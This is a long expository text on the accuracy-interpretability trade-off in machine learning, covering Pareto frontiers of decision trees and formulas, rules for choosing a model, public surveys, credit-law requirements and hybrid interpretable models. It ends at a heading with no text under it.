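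NSGA-II can't prove that its final population contains the true frontier. Another run, or a longer one, might find better models.

### Searching for formulas

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a symbolic regression program that returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. By default, complexity is the number of operators, variables and constants, so 3.2 + x has a complexity of three. Users can change this definition, because a function that looks strange to one scientist may be routine for another.

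PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas each. It repeatedly draws 12 formulas from a population, usually picks the best, and makes a copy with a random change, such as a different operator or an extra term. An accepted copy replaces the oldest formula rather than the worst, which keeps descendants of one early success from filling the population. After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants, and some formulas move between populations.

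The program simplifies formulas only occasionally, because a pointless formula can be a step towards a useful one. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but changing one letter gives x × x − x × y.

A fixed penalty on complexity, like λ, could draw the whole population towards one size of formula. PySR instead penalises whichever complexities have recently been common in the population, so it keeps exploring both short and long formulas. Its list of results resembles what the constraint method would give if run at every limit, except that each entry has an exact size rather than a maximum size. Such a list can include dominated entries, so it still needs a check for them. For example, the best loan tree with exactly eight leaves is C, which B dominates.

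PySR isn't guaranteed to find the best formula of any given size, and a formula that fits well can still be wrong in ways the score doesn't measure. In *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression*, Aravanis, Chrimatopoulos and colleagues (2025) used PySR on simulated fluid flow through a rectangular channel, limiting formulas to a complexity of 25. The formula for the fluid's velocity had an average error below 0.01%. They warn that accurate formulas may still break physical laws, and they add a second program that rejects formulas that violate rules written by an expert.

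### Frontiers for explaining a black box

An operator who already has a black-box model may want a simple model that imitates it. Accuracy on the frontier then means agreement with the black box, which can differ a lot from agreement with the true outcomes. If the black box is wrong about 20% of loans and a small decision tree agrees with it on 90%, the tree's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

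*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) computes the whole frontier for such imitations. One of its black boxes decides whether an aircraft taxiing along a runway can rely on its camera system. The imitations are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Each diagram gets an explainability score between 0 and 1, which is higher if the diagram is small and if it uses questions the user prefers.

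The program runs the black box on random inputs and records the outputs. It then translates the search for a diagram into a list of yes-or-no conditions. Some are compulsory, such as the rules for a valid diagram, and others carry weights, such as matching the black box's output on a particular input or leaving a node unused. A general-purpose solver finds the diagram that meets every compulsory condition and has the highest total weight from the other conditions it meets.

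That diagram is one point on the frontier, and it divides the chart into four regions:

- Diagrams that are better on both measures can't exist, or the first diagram would not be on the frontier.
- Diagrams that are worse on both are dominated.
- Diagrams with more agreement but less explainability may include further frontier points.
- So may diagrams with more explainability but less agreement.

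The program searches the last two regions by running the solver again with limits on explainability, and divides them further whenever it finds a new point. These limits let it find points that a weighted sum alone would miss. In the loan example, after finding B and E, it would search between 6 and 11 leaves. Only C and D are in that range, and the solver would return D at any λ below 2.

For the aircraft, one diagram agreed with the black box on 94% of the samples and had an explainability score of 0.71. Another agreed on 90% and scored 0.89. This second diagram classifies the camera as reliable at any time of day if the aircraft starts within half a metre of the centreline, and otherwise only in the morning and within 2.5 metres. An operator who saw only the more accurate diagram would not know how much simpler it could be with four percentage points less agreement.

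The search provably finds one diagram for every point on the frontier, as measured on the sampled inputs. With 333 samples and diagrams of up to seven nodes, the aircraft frontier had seven points. The median solver run took about six seconds, and the slowest took 389. For a loan-approval neural network, the slowest run took 1,299 seconds with 608 samples.

Torfah and colleagues chose the number of samples so that, with 95% confidence, a diagram's agreement with the black box would be within five percentage points of the best possible. But the formula they used assumes that some diagram in the class matches the black box exactly. For the aircraft, they recommend the diagram with 94% agreement to a user who cares only about accuracy, which suggests that no exact match exists. Their other formula, which doesn't make this assumption, would require about 14,000 samples instead of 333, and the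 solver's problem grows with every sample.

*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gains speed by accepting a weaker guarantee. Its program spends half its time on a tree search that builds candidate decision trees one question at a time and keeps the best it finds. A solver then checks a small window around each candidate for a tree that dominates it. If the solver finds one, that tree replaces the candidate and the program checks again. Once the solver finds none, the candidate is locally Pareto-optimal.

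A dominated tree can pass this check if the better tree lies outside the window. With a window of two leaves by two percentage points, C would pass, because B has three fewer leaves. The program would reject C only if it had also found B.

With a 20-minute limit, the 2021 tool finished on two of the four main test problems. On those two, the tree search alone found eight of the 12 frontier points. On the other two, which had more features, the 2021 tool returned nothing. The new program returned at least four trees for each and verified two of them as locally optimal, so the frontier it gives for problems of that size is only partly checked.

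### Error bars on the frontier

All these algorithms treat the measured scores as exact, although the scores come from a limited number of samples. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, the solver replaced a tree with an equally explainable one, which raised agreement with the black box from 91.6% to 91.8% of samples. There were about 435 samples, so the improvement was a single sample. The sampling guarantee in that experiment allowed an error of 25 percentage points.

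The evidence that one model on the frontier is more accurate than another comes mainly from the cases where they disagree. Suppose the bank tests B and D on the same 1,000 applicants, and they disagree on 50. If D is right on 30 of these and B on the other 20, D makes ten fewer mistakes, which is the one-point gap in the example. The standard error of that difference is about seven mistakes, so the gap could easily be luck. If they disagreed on only 12 applicants and D was right on 11, the gap would still be ten mistakes, but its standard error would be about 3.5, so the evidence would be much stronger.

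The house-price results also show why models should be compared on the same test. The most accurate evolved model's error varied by about $6,000 between runs, more than the gap between its error and the compromise model's in any single run. But its error was lower than the compromise model's in all five runs, so the difference in accuracy between these two points on the frontier is probably real.

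Another problem with searching through many models is that the one that scores best is often partly lucky. If 100 trees all had a true error of 15% and their test results were independent, the best would appear to have an error of about 12% on 1,000 applicants. Real trees make many of the same predictions, so the effect is usually smaller. But there are far more large trees than small ones, so large trees have more chances to be lucky, and extra leaves look more useful than they are. GOSDT and TreeFARMS also compute their scores on training data, which makes large trees look even better. An analyst can correct for both effects by remeasuring the frontier trees' error on data not used in the search.

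Some of the points may then disappear. Torfah and colleagues ran each of their three problems with a smaller and a larger set of samples. With the larger set, the number of points on the frontier fell from seven to five for the aircraft, from seven to four for the loan network, and from four to three for a network that predicts whether a program can prove a theorem. Three comparisons can't establish the cause, but we would expect this drop if some of the original steps were due to chance.

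## Rules for choosing a point

Suppose the bank has remeasured its trees on fresh data and trusts the results. Five trees are on the frontier (A, B, D, E and F), and the bank wants to use one of them for every applicant. Any rule for picking one implies how many extra leaves the bank would accept to avoid one mistake. Some rules require the bank to choose that number openly. In others, it depends on the shape of the chart or the size of the test set, so it is easy to miss.

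### Tolerances and standard errors

A common rule is to set a tolerance for lost accuracy and choose the simplest model within it. F has the lowest error, 11%. With a tolerance of one or two percentage points, the bank would choose E, which has 12 leaves. With three points it would choose D, and with four it would choose B.

A tolerance rule ignores any loss of accuracy up to a set limit and rejects anything larger. Raising a bank's limit from 3.9 to 4.0 points therefore changes its choice from a tree with nine leaves to one with five. The limit also leaves out what a mistake costs. One point is ten mistakes per 1,000 applicants, which matters far more if each costs $20,000 than if each costs $200.

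The one-standard-error rule, which comes from Breiman's work on CART, uses the data to set how much extra error to accept. Analysts estimate the standard error of the best model's error rate, usually from cross-validation results, then choose the simplest model whose error rate is no more than one standard error above the best model's. For an error rate p measured on n applicants, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the trees' measured errors stay the same, the choice depends on the number of test applicants as follows.

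| Test applicants | Standard error for F | Highest error allowed | Tree chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 points | 15.4% | B |
| 100 | 3.1 points | 14.1% | D |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 12.4% | E |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 11.3% | F |

Under this rule, more test data leads the bank to choose bigger trees, even though the loans, the loan officers and the cost of a mistake are all the same. The rule is a sensible way to avoid leaves that only fit noise. But a standard error measures how precisely the bank knows F's error, so the bank can't use it to decide whether a real gain of one point is worth 28 extra leaves.

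### The knee and the ratio

On a chart of the frontier, many people would pick the knee, where the curve bends most sharply and adding leaves starts to improve accuracy much less. One way to find it is to rescale both axes from 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the two ends of the frontier, and take the point furthest below the line. For the loan trees, that point is E.

The frontier spans 38 leaves and nine points of error, so the rescaling makes one leaf equivalent to 9/38, or about 0.24 points. The method is therefore the same as the weighted sum from the previous section with λ at 0.24, which also returned E. If the bank rules out F because nobody could learn 40 rules, the frontier spans ten leaves and eight points, and λ rises to 0.8. The knee then moves from E to B, even though F was not the tree originally chosen.

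Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The Sharpe predictor for fairness in machine learning*, borrow a rule from finance. The Sharpe ratio ranks investments by their return above that of a riskless investment, divided by their risk. Liu and Vicente replace risk with a measure of unfairness, and return with the amount by which a model's loss falls below a reference loss. With leaves in place of unfairness, the rule is to choose the tree with the highest

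ratio = (reference error − error) / leaves

If the reference is above every model's loss, the winner is always on the frontier, because a model that dominated it would have a higher ratio. Somebody still has to choose the reference, although Liu and Vicente present this rule as a way to avoid choosing an artificial weight or threshold. If 23% of applicants default, a natural reference is the 23% error from predicting repayment for everyone. B then scores (23 − 15)/5 = 1.6, and A is next with 1.5. A reference of 25% puts A ahead of B, with scores of 2.5 and 2.0.

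The ratio also depends on what counts as zero complexity. If the bank counts questions instead of leaves, every count falls by one, which adds no information about the trees. But with the reference at 23%, A then scores 3/1 = 3 and B scores 8/4 = 2, so the winner changes from B to A.

### Putting a price on mistakes

A utility function makes explicit how much accuracy the operator would trade for interpretability. It scores every option, and the operator picks the one with the highest score. Suppose training and checking cost the bank $1,000 per leaf for every 1,000 applicants. If a mistake costs $2,000 on average, tree E has the lowest total cost at $252,000, followed by F at $260,000. The cheapest tree is B at $200 per mistake and F at $5,000.

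This is also a weighted sum, so it can never select D, but its weight is an amount of money that a loan officer or an auditor can dispute. One average price may be too crude for the bank, since a default usually costs it more than turning away a good customer does.

In mammography, accuracy can be a poor proxy for utility. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) simulates a screening programme in which 0.8% of the women have cancer. A false alarm costs $1,191 in follow-up care, while a missed cancer can lead to a claim of $250,000 or more. The model scores each image and flags those above a threshold that the operator sets. The threshold that maximises accuracy flags only 0.01% of examinations and finds about 1% of the cancers, because calling every woman healthy is already right 99.2% of the time.

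A threshold chosen to limit the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios flags 15.9% of examinations and finds 67% of the cancers. It makes many more mistakes than the accuracy-maximising threshold, nearly all of them false alarms. But losses in the worst scenarios are 77% higher with the accuracy-maximising threshold. An operator in this position would need to plot expected harm instead of error before looking for a knee or setting a tolerance.

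### Mistakes that remain after review

The rules so far count a model's own mistakes. If people review its predictions, what matters is how many mistakes get past them. Let e be the model's error rate and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct. The error rate that remains is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose loan officers review every prediction and catch half of B's mistakes, because they can remember its five rules and notice when one doesn't fit the applicant. They catch 30% of E's mistakes and only 5% of F's. These catch rates are invented. The table shows mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

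| Tree | Before review | After review | With catch rates halved | With no catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 150 | 75 | 112.5 | 150 |
| E | 120 | 84 | 102 | 120 |
| F | 110 | 104.5 | 107.25 | 110 |

With the original catch rates, B leads to the most accurate decisions, although it is the least accurate of the three trees. If officers catch half as many mistakes, E does best, and if they catch none, F does. When officers catch 30% of E's mistakes, they must catch more than 44% of B's for B to beat E. In general, a simpler model helps if the share of mistakes left uncaught falls by a larger percentage than the number of mistakes rises. Moving from E to B raises the number of mistakes by 25% but cuts the uncaught share from 70% to 50%, a 29% drop.

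The catch rates have to come from a test with the bank's own officers, because a readable model doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's coefficients were sometimes worse at correcting its largest mistakes. If officers caught 5% of B's mistakes and 30% of F's, 142.5 mistakes would remain with B and 77 with F.

Reviewers also overturn correct predictions, which the formula leaves out. B gets 850 applicants right. If officers wrongly overrule 2% of those, they add 17 mistakes, and B's total rises from 75 to 92. That is worse than E's 84, unless officers also overrule E wrongly. A full version of the formula is

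e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

where o is the share of correct predictions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Their time has a price too. At three minutes per applicant, reviewing 1,000 takes 50 hours. And if the mistakes they catch are mostly the cheap ones, counting mistakes overstates the benefit.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki have a formal result of the same kind. They let ζ (zeta) stand for interpretability, from 0 for a black box to 1 for full transparency. Reviewers catch a share ξ × g(ζ) of the errors, where ξ (xi) is the most they could catch and g rises from 0 to 1. The remaining risk is then the original risk multiplied by 1 − ξ × g(ζ), which matches the formula above with c = ξ × g(ζ). Reaching level ζ costs k(ζ), in money. If P is the insurance premium without any interpretability, the best level between the two extremes is where

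k′(ζ) = P × ξ × g′(ζ)

At that level, a little more interpretability would cost exactly as much as it would save in premiums.

In the mammography example, ζ is the share of examinations that a radiologist reviews alongside the AI system, and a full review catches half of the errors. The best ζ is 0.33 for screening and 0.46 for women who already have symptoms or an abnormal result. Reviewing a third of the screening examinations would catch about 9% of the errors, save about $130,000 a year in premiums, and cost about $60,000.

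Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki make the generous assumption that this cost grows with the cube of ζ. They reason that a partial review can focus on uncertain cases. At the full fee of $34.93 per reading, reviewing a third of the 50,000 examinations would cost about $580,000, far more than the saving. Their model also keeps the classifier fixed, so interpretability never lowers its accuracy. A hospital can use the model to decide how much review to buy for a given classifier, but the bank also needs the two error rates to choose between B and F.

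### Learning the exchange rate from choices

Most people could choose between B and E, even though few could say how many points of error a leaf is worth to them. Preference learning infers that exchange rate, λ, from choices between models. If a manager's preferences follow the weighted sum, choosing E over B means λ is below 0.43, and choosing E over F means it is above 0.036. Those two choices are enough to select E from the whole frontier.

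Real answers are less consistent, so these methods usually treat a choice as evidence rather than proof. A common model says that the probability of choosing option i is

exp(Uᵢ/T) / (exp(U₁/T) + … + exp(Uₙ/T))

where U is an option's utility to the person and T is how erratic their choices are. If T is 0.2 and one of two options is better by 0.2, the person picks it 73% of the time. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the manager prefers E by that margin or B by the same margin. After one choice of E, the probability that the manager really prefers E is 73%. After a second, it is 88%, if the two answers are independent.

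*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions for a related problem, the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Differential privacy protects the people in a data set by adding noise during training, so that no single record has much effect on the result. Stronger privacy usually means lower accuracy. The constraint method gives one point on the frontier for each level of privacy.

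Their program alternates between two tasks. In one, it trains models at a new privacy level and fits an S-shaped curve to the points found so far, which lets it estimate the whole frontier from a few points. In the other, it shows the decision-maker a hypothetical frontier and asks for their favourite point. Picking one point from a curve of 100 is evidence that the decision-maker prefers it to the other 99, so it provides more information than a choice between two models. In both tasks, the program takes the step with the largest expected improvement to the final choice.

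The utility function in this method divides each objective by its weight and takes the lowest result, so, unlike in a weighted sum, a good score on one objective can't make up for a bad score on the other. Such a function can select any point on the frontier, including D. For the loan trees, we can rescale accuracy and simplicity so that each runs from 0 for the worst tree on the frontier to 1 for the best. With weights of 0.45 for accuracy and 0.55 for simplicity, D scores 1.48, E 1.34 and B 1.23.

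On six real data sets, the program found the best trade-off with less computing and fewer questions than existing methods. However, the decision-makers were simulated using the utility function and choice model that the program assumed. People may be less predictable, and their preferences may shift as they learn what is possible. A bank that used the method would also have to show its managers actual trees, because "12 leaves" means little to someone who has never tried to explain a tree to an applicant.

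### What people choose

In surveys about AI, people say they want explanations, but many would give them up for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated how important it was that they could understand various AI systems, and the average was 3.7 in both countries on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce. In another study, with 261 people, ratings were only slightly lower for systems with 90% accuracy than for systems with 60%.

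Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In samples of 112 and 1,344 people, the average answer favored accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This preference was slightly stronger when stakes were high and resources scarce, which is also when people had rated explanations most important.

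An operator can't use these answers to choose a point on the frontier. One end of the slider was an AI that is never accurate, which nobody wants, while the bank is choosing between errors of 11% and 15%. The instructions also defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues say may have made accuracy seem more important.

The options were more concrete in a British study, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). Two citizens' juries of 18 people, in Manchester and Coventry, each spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully, the second matched the expert and explained its decisions partly, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave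 no explanation.

| Use | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons suggest that they considered what a person could do with an explanation. A patient who gets a kidney mainly needs it to be a good match. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there was always one best person for a job. They also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice.

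The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast. On the medical questions, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes, but on the other two they heard from people who would use the systems. The hiring result also varied by city. Jurors in Manchester split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose partial explanation.

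In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to imagine operating an AI system and to choose one for use in medicine, hiring, finance or law. Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in the other fields. Showing them an error rate instead of an accuracy rate made no difference, nor did requiring them to justify their decision.

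Other medical surveys disagree about whether patients value explainability or accuracy more. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Such percentages depend on the options in the survey, since accuracy looks unimportant if the options differ little in accuracy. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature. It also reports that people were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI if a clinician was present.

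In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. Several features of the systems varied independently.

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
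| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 points |

If the effects are linear, an explanation influenced choices about as much as a nine-percentage-point cut in wrongful rejections. That is more than the gap between B and F, though Wang and colleagues caution against treating such effects as exchange rates. Respondents also chose without a description of what the explanation would contain.

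Applicants valued explanations and appeals about the same as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. If they wanted them only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in systems that made more mistakes. The oversight formula gives an explanation no value unless someone catches a mistake, so it leaves out something that matters to applicants.

All of these choices were hypothetical. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, warns that hypothetical choices may not match what people do in real life, and that respondents may simplify a difficult trade-off so they can answer.

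### The case for accuracy in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come first in medicine. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should judge a diagnostic system by whether careful testing has shown it to be reliable. London also holds that other methods can achieve much of what people want from interpretability. For safety, one such method is to check a system's accuracy on varied datasets, according to Fazelpour's *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024).

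Drugs also show the risk of not knowing why something works. Nussberger and colleagues point out that an effective drug with an unknown mechanism can have dangerous side effects when a patient takes it with another drug. They see a similar risk when a hospital combines an AI system for diagnosis with another for rationing treatment. Testing each system separately could miss problems that arise only when they are used together.

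Fazelpour accepts that the most accurate model may be hard to interpret, but denies that a hospital necessarily gives up accurate decisions by choosing a less accurate model. One reason is that a model can be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. In a well-known American case, an algorithm used patients' healthcare spending as a stand-in for their need for care, and spending was an especially unreliable guide for Black patients. A model could predict spending very well and still be wrong about who was sick. Measures of interpretability can also fail to capture what interpretability is meant to achieve, such as trust. In one study, people trusted predictions less when they learned that a simple decision tree had made them.

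The main reply to London is that medical AI usually advises a doctor, so what matters is how accurate the doctor and the model are together. A less accurate model can improve their joint decisions if the doctor understands when to overrule it. An update can also raise a model's overall accuracy while adding mistakes in the cases where doctors had learned to rely on it. Fazelpour cites research on accepting a less accurate update to keep the model predictable to its users.

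Much of this disagreement is about how many of a model's mistakes doctors catch. If they catch the same share with either model, the more accurate one leads to better decisions, as London would expect. The readable model leads to better decisions only if doctors catch enough extra mistakes to make up for the ones it adds. Fazelpour shows that this can happen, but acknowledges that some explanations have made experts less vigilant. A hospital could find out whether it happens with its own doctors by testing both models with them. If no doctor reviews the output, this reply to London doesn't apply, but the worry about measuring the wrong thing still does.

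### Who should choose

The operator usually picks the point, but other people bear many of the consequences. In the mammography example, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. A provider that considers only its premiums would have radiologists review a third of the screening examinations, while one that also counts the losses and capital costs it bears itself would have radiologists review every examination. Neither calculation includes the harm to a patient who never makes a claim.

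Operators may also have reasons not to want an explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a study by the economist Alex Chan in which people made loan decisions. They readily used an AI system's predictions, but were less eager to see explanations when their financial incentives conflicted with fairness. A bank whose managers earn bonuses on profitable loans might therefore choose F and sincerely believe it did so for accuracy.

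Asking the people affected would correct some of this, but they don't agree with each other either. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a general right to an explanation may go against what the public wants, and that policy should differ between fields. But even for strokes, where no juror chose the fully explained system, ten of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation. If the hospital has bought a system that can't give explanations, patients who care about them have no remedy, whereas patients who don't care can ignore any they are given.

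Experts and the public can also disagree about what a field needs. Fazelpour describes an argument by Babic and colleagues that accuracy may come first in diagnosis, but interpretability should come first when a hospital allocates scarce resources, because fair procedure matters more there. However, for allocating donor kidneys, which are scarce, 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system that gave no explanations.

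The law could set a minimum level of interpretability to protect people who need reasons, and the operator could choose among the models that meet it. The operator would then publish the exchange rate it used and the catch rates it measured, so that applicants or patients could challenge both.

### Legal minimums

A legal minimum works like the constraint method, in that it limits how opaque a system may be and leaves the choice within that limit open. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets such limits for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for operators to interpret the output and use it properly. Under Article 86, if an operator bases a decision on a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can ask for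 a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Under the 2024 text, these duties on credit scoring were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest, so a bank has to check which date applies. Article 86 goes further than the EU's earlier data protection law in one respect. Van der Veer and colleagues note that the earlier law mentioned a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding.

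In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons. The official commentary on the Act's regulation adds that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender can't meet this standard with a plausible but inaccurate explanation that a separate program generates for a black-box model.

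None of these rules requires an interpretable model or sets a maximum number of leaves. A bank could use a neural network if it had a reliable way to extract the main reasons for each refusal. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* argues that a financial firm's options are limited by regulation and budgets as well as by accuracy and explainability. A bank might well decide that proving the extracted reasons were accurate would cost more than the network was worth. The loan trees don't have this problem, because even F, with 40 leaves, gives each refused applicant a single path of questions and answers. The law would therefore let the bank use any tree on its frontier.

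## Changing the point from case to case

A bank that chooses one decision tree uses it for every applicant, whether they want $500 for a car repair or $500,000 for a house. It could instead decide for each applicant how readable the decision has to be. Most research on this idea combines an interpretable model and a black box in a hybrid model, which sends each case to one or the other. The hybrid's coverage, which some researchers call its transparency, is the share of cases that the interpretable model decides.

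### Rules for the easy cases

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Tong Wang, 2018) starts from the idea that many cases don't need a black box. Wang's hybrid model has a few rules that predict yes and a few that predict no. It checks the yes rules first, then the no rules, and passes any case that matches none of them to the black box. When a rule matches, it is the whole reason for the decision, so the explanation must be faithful.

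The training program looks for the set of rules with the lowest score:

score = error + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × coverage

The operator chooses θ₁ and θ₂. If θ₂ is 0.1, for example, a gain of ten percentage points in coverage offsets an increase of one percentage point in error.

Training begins with a finished black box, whose predictions stay fixed. The program lists candidate rules, leaving out those that cover too few cases to be worth their penalty. It starts with no rules at all, so the black box decides everything, and then repeatedly makes one of three changes, each about equally often:

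- It removes a rule, to make the model simpler.
- It adds a rule, to raise coverage.
- It picks a misclassified case and tries to correct it. If the black box made the mistake, the program adds a rule that gets the case right. If a rule made it, the program removes that rule or adds one that overrides it.

The program accepts changes that lower the score. Early in the search it also accepts many that raise it, so it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre set of rules.

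Wang measured how much coverage the rules could reach before the hybrid became less accurate than the black box alone.

| Prediction task | Coverage with a random forest | Coverage with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 91% | 90% |
| Effects of violence on young people | 82% | 78% |
| Reoffending after prison | 82% | 65% |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 10% | 20% |

No hybrid needed more than five rules. These hybrids are the best of many models compared on test data, so luck probably inflates the figures a little. On the data about young people, accuracy stayed almost flat up to about 70% coverage and then fell quickly.

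Covering cases with rules reduced accuracy much more in another of Wang's tests. A neural network used a week of data on donations and activity to predict with 96% accuracy whether an online appeal for medical bills would fail. A hybrid whose seven rules covered 82% of appeals was only 77% accurate. The rules used only facts available on the first day, so they could give an earlier warning, but the operator would have to value that highly to accept the lower accuracy.

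An invented example shows how explanations can cost nothing. Suppose a black box misjudges 8% of the easier 60% of loan applicants and 15.5% of the other 40%. Its overall error is

0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 15.5% = 11%

Now the bank finds a few rules that cover the easier 60% and also misjudge 8% of them. The hybrid still makes 110 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, but it explains 600 of the decisions. If the bank measures interpretability by coverage, the hybrid dominates the black box. (The two may still treat people differently. If the rules and the black box make their mistakes on different applicants, they disagree about 96 of the 600.)

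Coverage counts every explained decision equally, which may not suit a bank. If all the rules predict repayment, the black box makes every refusal, and refusals are the decisions for which the law requires reasons. The bank would have to measure coverage among refused applicants separately.

### Which part to train first

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) classifies hybrids by the order in which their parts are trained. Wang's method belongs to the Post-Black-Box group, which trains the black box first and then fits the rules around it. An operator can therefore add rules to a model it already owns, and the rules can correct some of the black box's known mistakes.

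Pre-Black-Box methods train the rules first. The black box then trains on all the data, with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover, so that it can specialise in them. With a moderate setting, a mistake on an uncovered case counts about 2.7 times as much as one on a covered case. Specialising improved the black box's accuracy on the uncovered cases by up to 2.27 percentage points. Too much specialisation can cause overfitting, because there may be few uncovered cases. A third approach would train both parts together, but Ferry and colleagues leave it to future work because it would need a single framework for two very different kinds of model.

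They also found that Wang's method gives the operator poor control over coverage. On census income data, coverage jumped from 0 to about 50% at one value of θ₂, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results. Their program, HybridCORELS, uses the constraint method instead. The operator sets a minimum coverage, and the program finds the best rule list that meets it, using the same kind of search that produced the three-rule list for predicting arrests.

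On two census data sets, the rules in HybridCORELS covered about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. On the COMPAS data, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box alone. One hybrid put three rules about age and prior crimes in front of a random forest. The rules covered 42.7% of defendants, and the hybrid's accuracy across all defendants was 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues suggest that simple rules can stop a complex model from overfitting on cases that don't need it. Their theory predicts a best level of coverage, but they warn that the prediction rests on a loose bound and that operators have to find the level by experiment.

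More recent hybrids use trees. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026), each leaf either makes a prediction or defers to the black box, with a penalty λ for each deferred case. Suppose 100 past applicants reached a leaf, and the tree's prediction was wrong for 20 of them and the black box's for 15. Deferring would have lowered the error rate by five percentage points, so the leaf defers if λ is smaller than that. As with a penalty on leaves, some points on the frontier are not the best choice at any λ.

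The bank may not need a special algorithm for this. Schwartz and colleagues took ordinary CART trees and decided afterwards which leaves should defer. Over 15 data sets, these trees were on average within 0.6 percentage points of those from an exact search that included deferral from the start. They also tested a tree that identifies 200 bird species from 112 named concepts. It explained 57% of its decisions and matched the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model, though a neural network still had to detect the concepts in each picture.

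*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of small trees. Each tree passes its difficult cases to the next, and only the last tree passes any to a black box. The table compares accuracy on three of the paper's data sets when the black box decides at most 25% of cases.

| Data set | Single tree | Sequence with a black box | Boosted trees alone |
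|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| FICO loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Rl, a standard test set | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

The sequence closed the whole gap for the house prices. The gap was already small for the loan data, as in Rudin's comparisons. The sequence came within two percentage points of boosted trees on all 25 data sets when the black box could decide about 40% of cases.

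### Who gets the explanations

A single tree gives all applicants the same kind of explanation, while a hybrid gives some a rule and others no explanation. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in coverage between groups defined by age, gender or race. They used four training methods and three data sets, and retrained each model 1,000 times on resampled data to obtain many hybrids of similar accuracy.

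The gaps were largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%, the range where hybrids are most useful. Several gaps approached 100 percentage points, meaning that rules made the predictions for nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in another. On the COMPAS data, hybrids trained by Wang's method generally covered African-American defendants less often than others.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues then made HybridCORELS reject any rule list with a gap above five points on the training data. The gaps on new data shrank, and accuracy hardly changed. But the constraint didn't help with another problem they had found. Many individuals get a rule from one hybrid and the black box from another that is equally accurate. A refused applicant might get no reasons because of which records the bank happened to train on.

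### Explaining the cases that matter most

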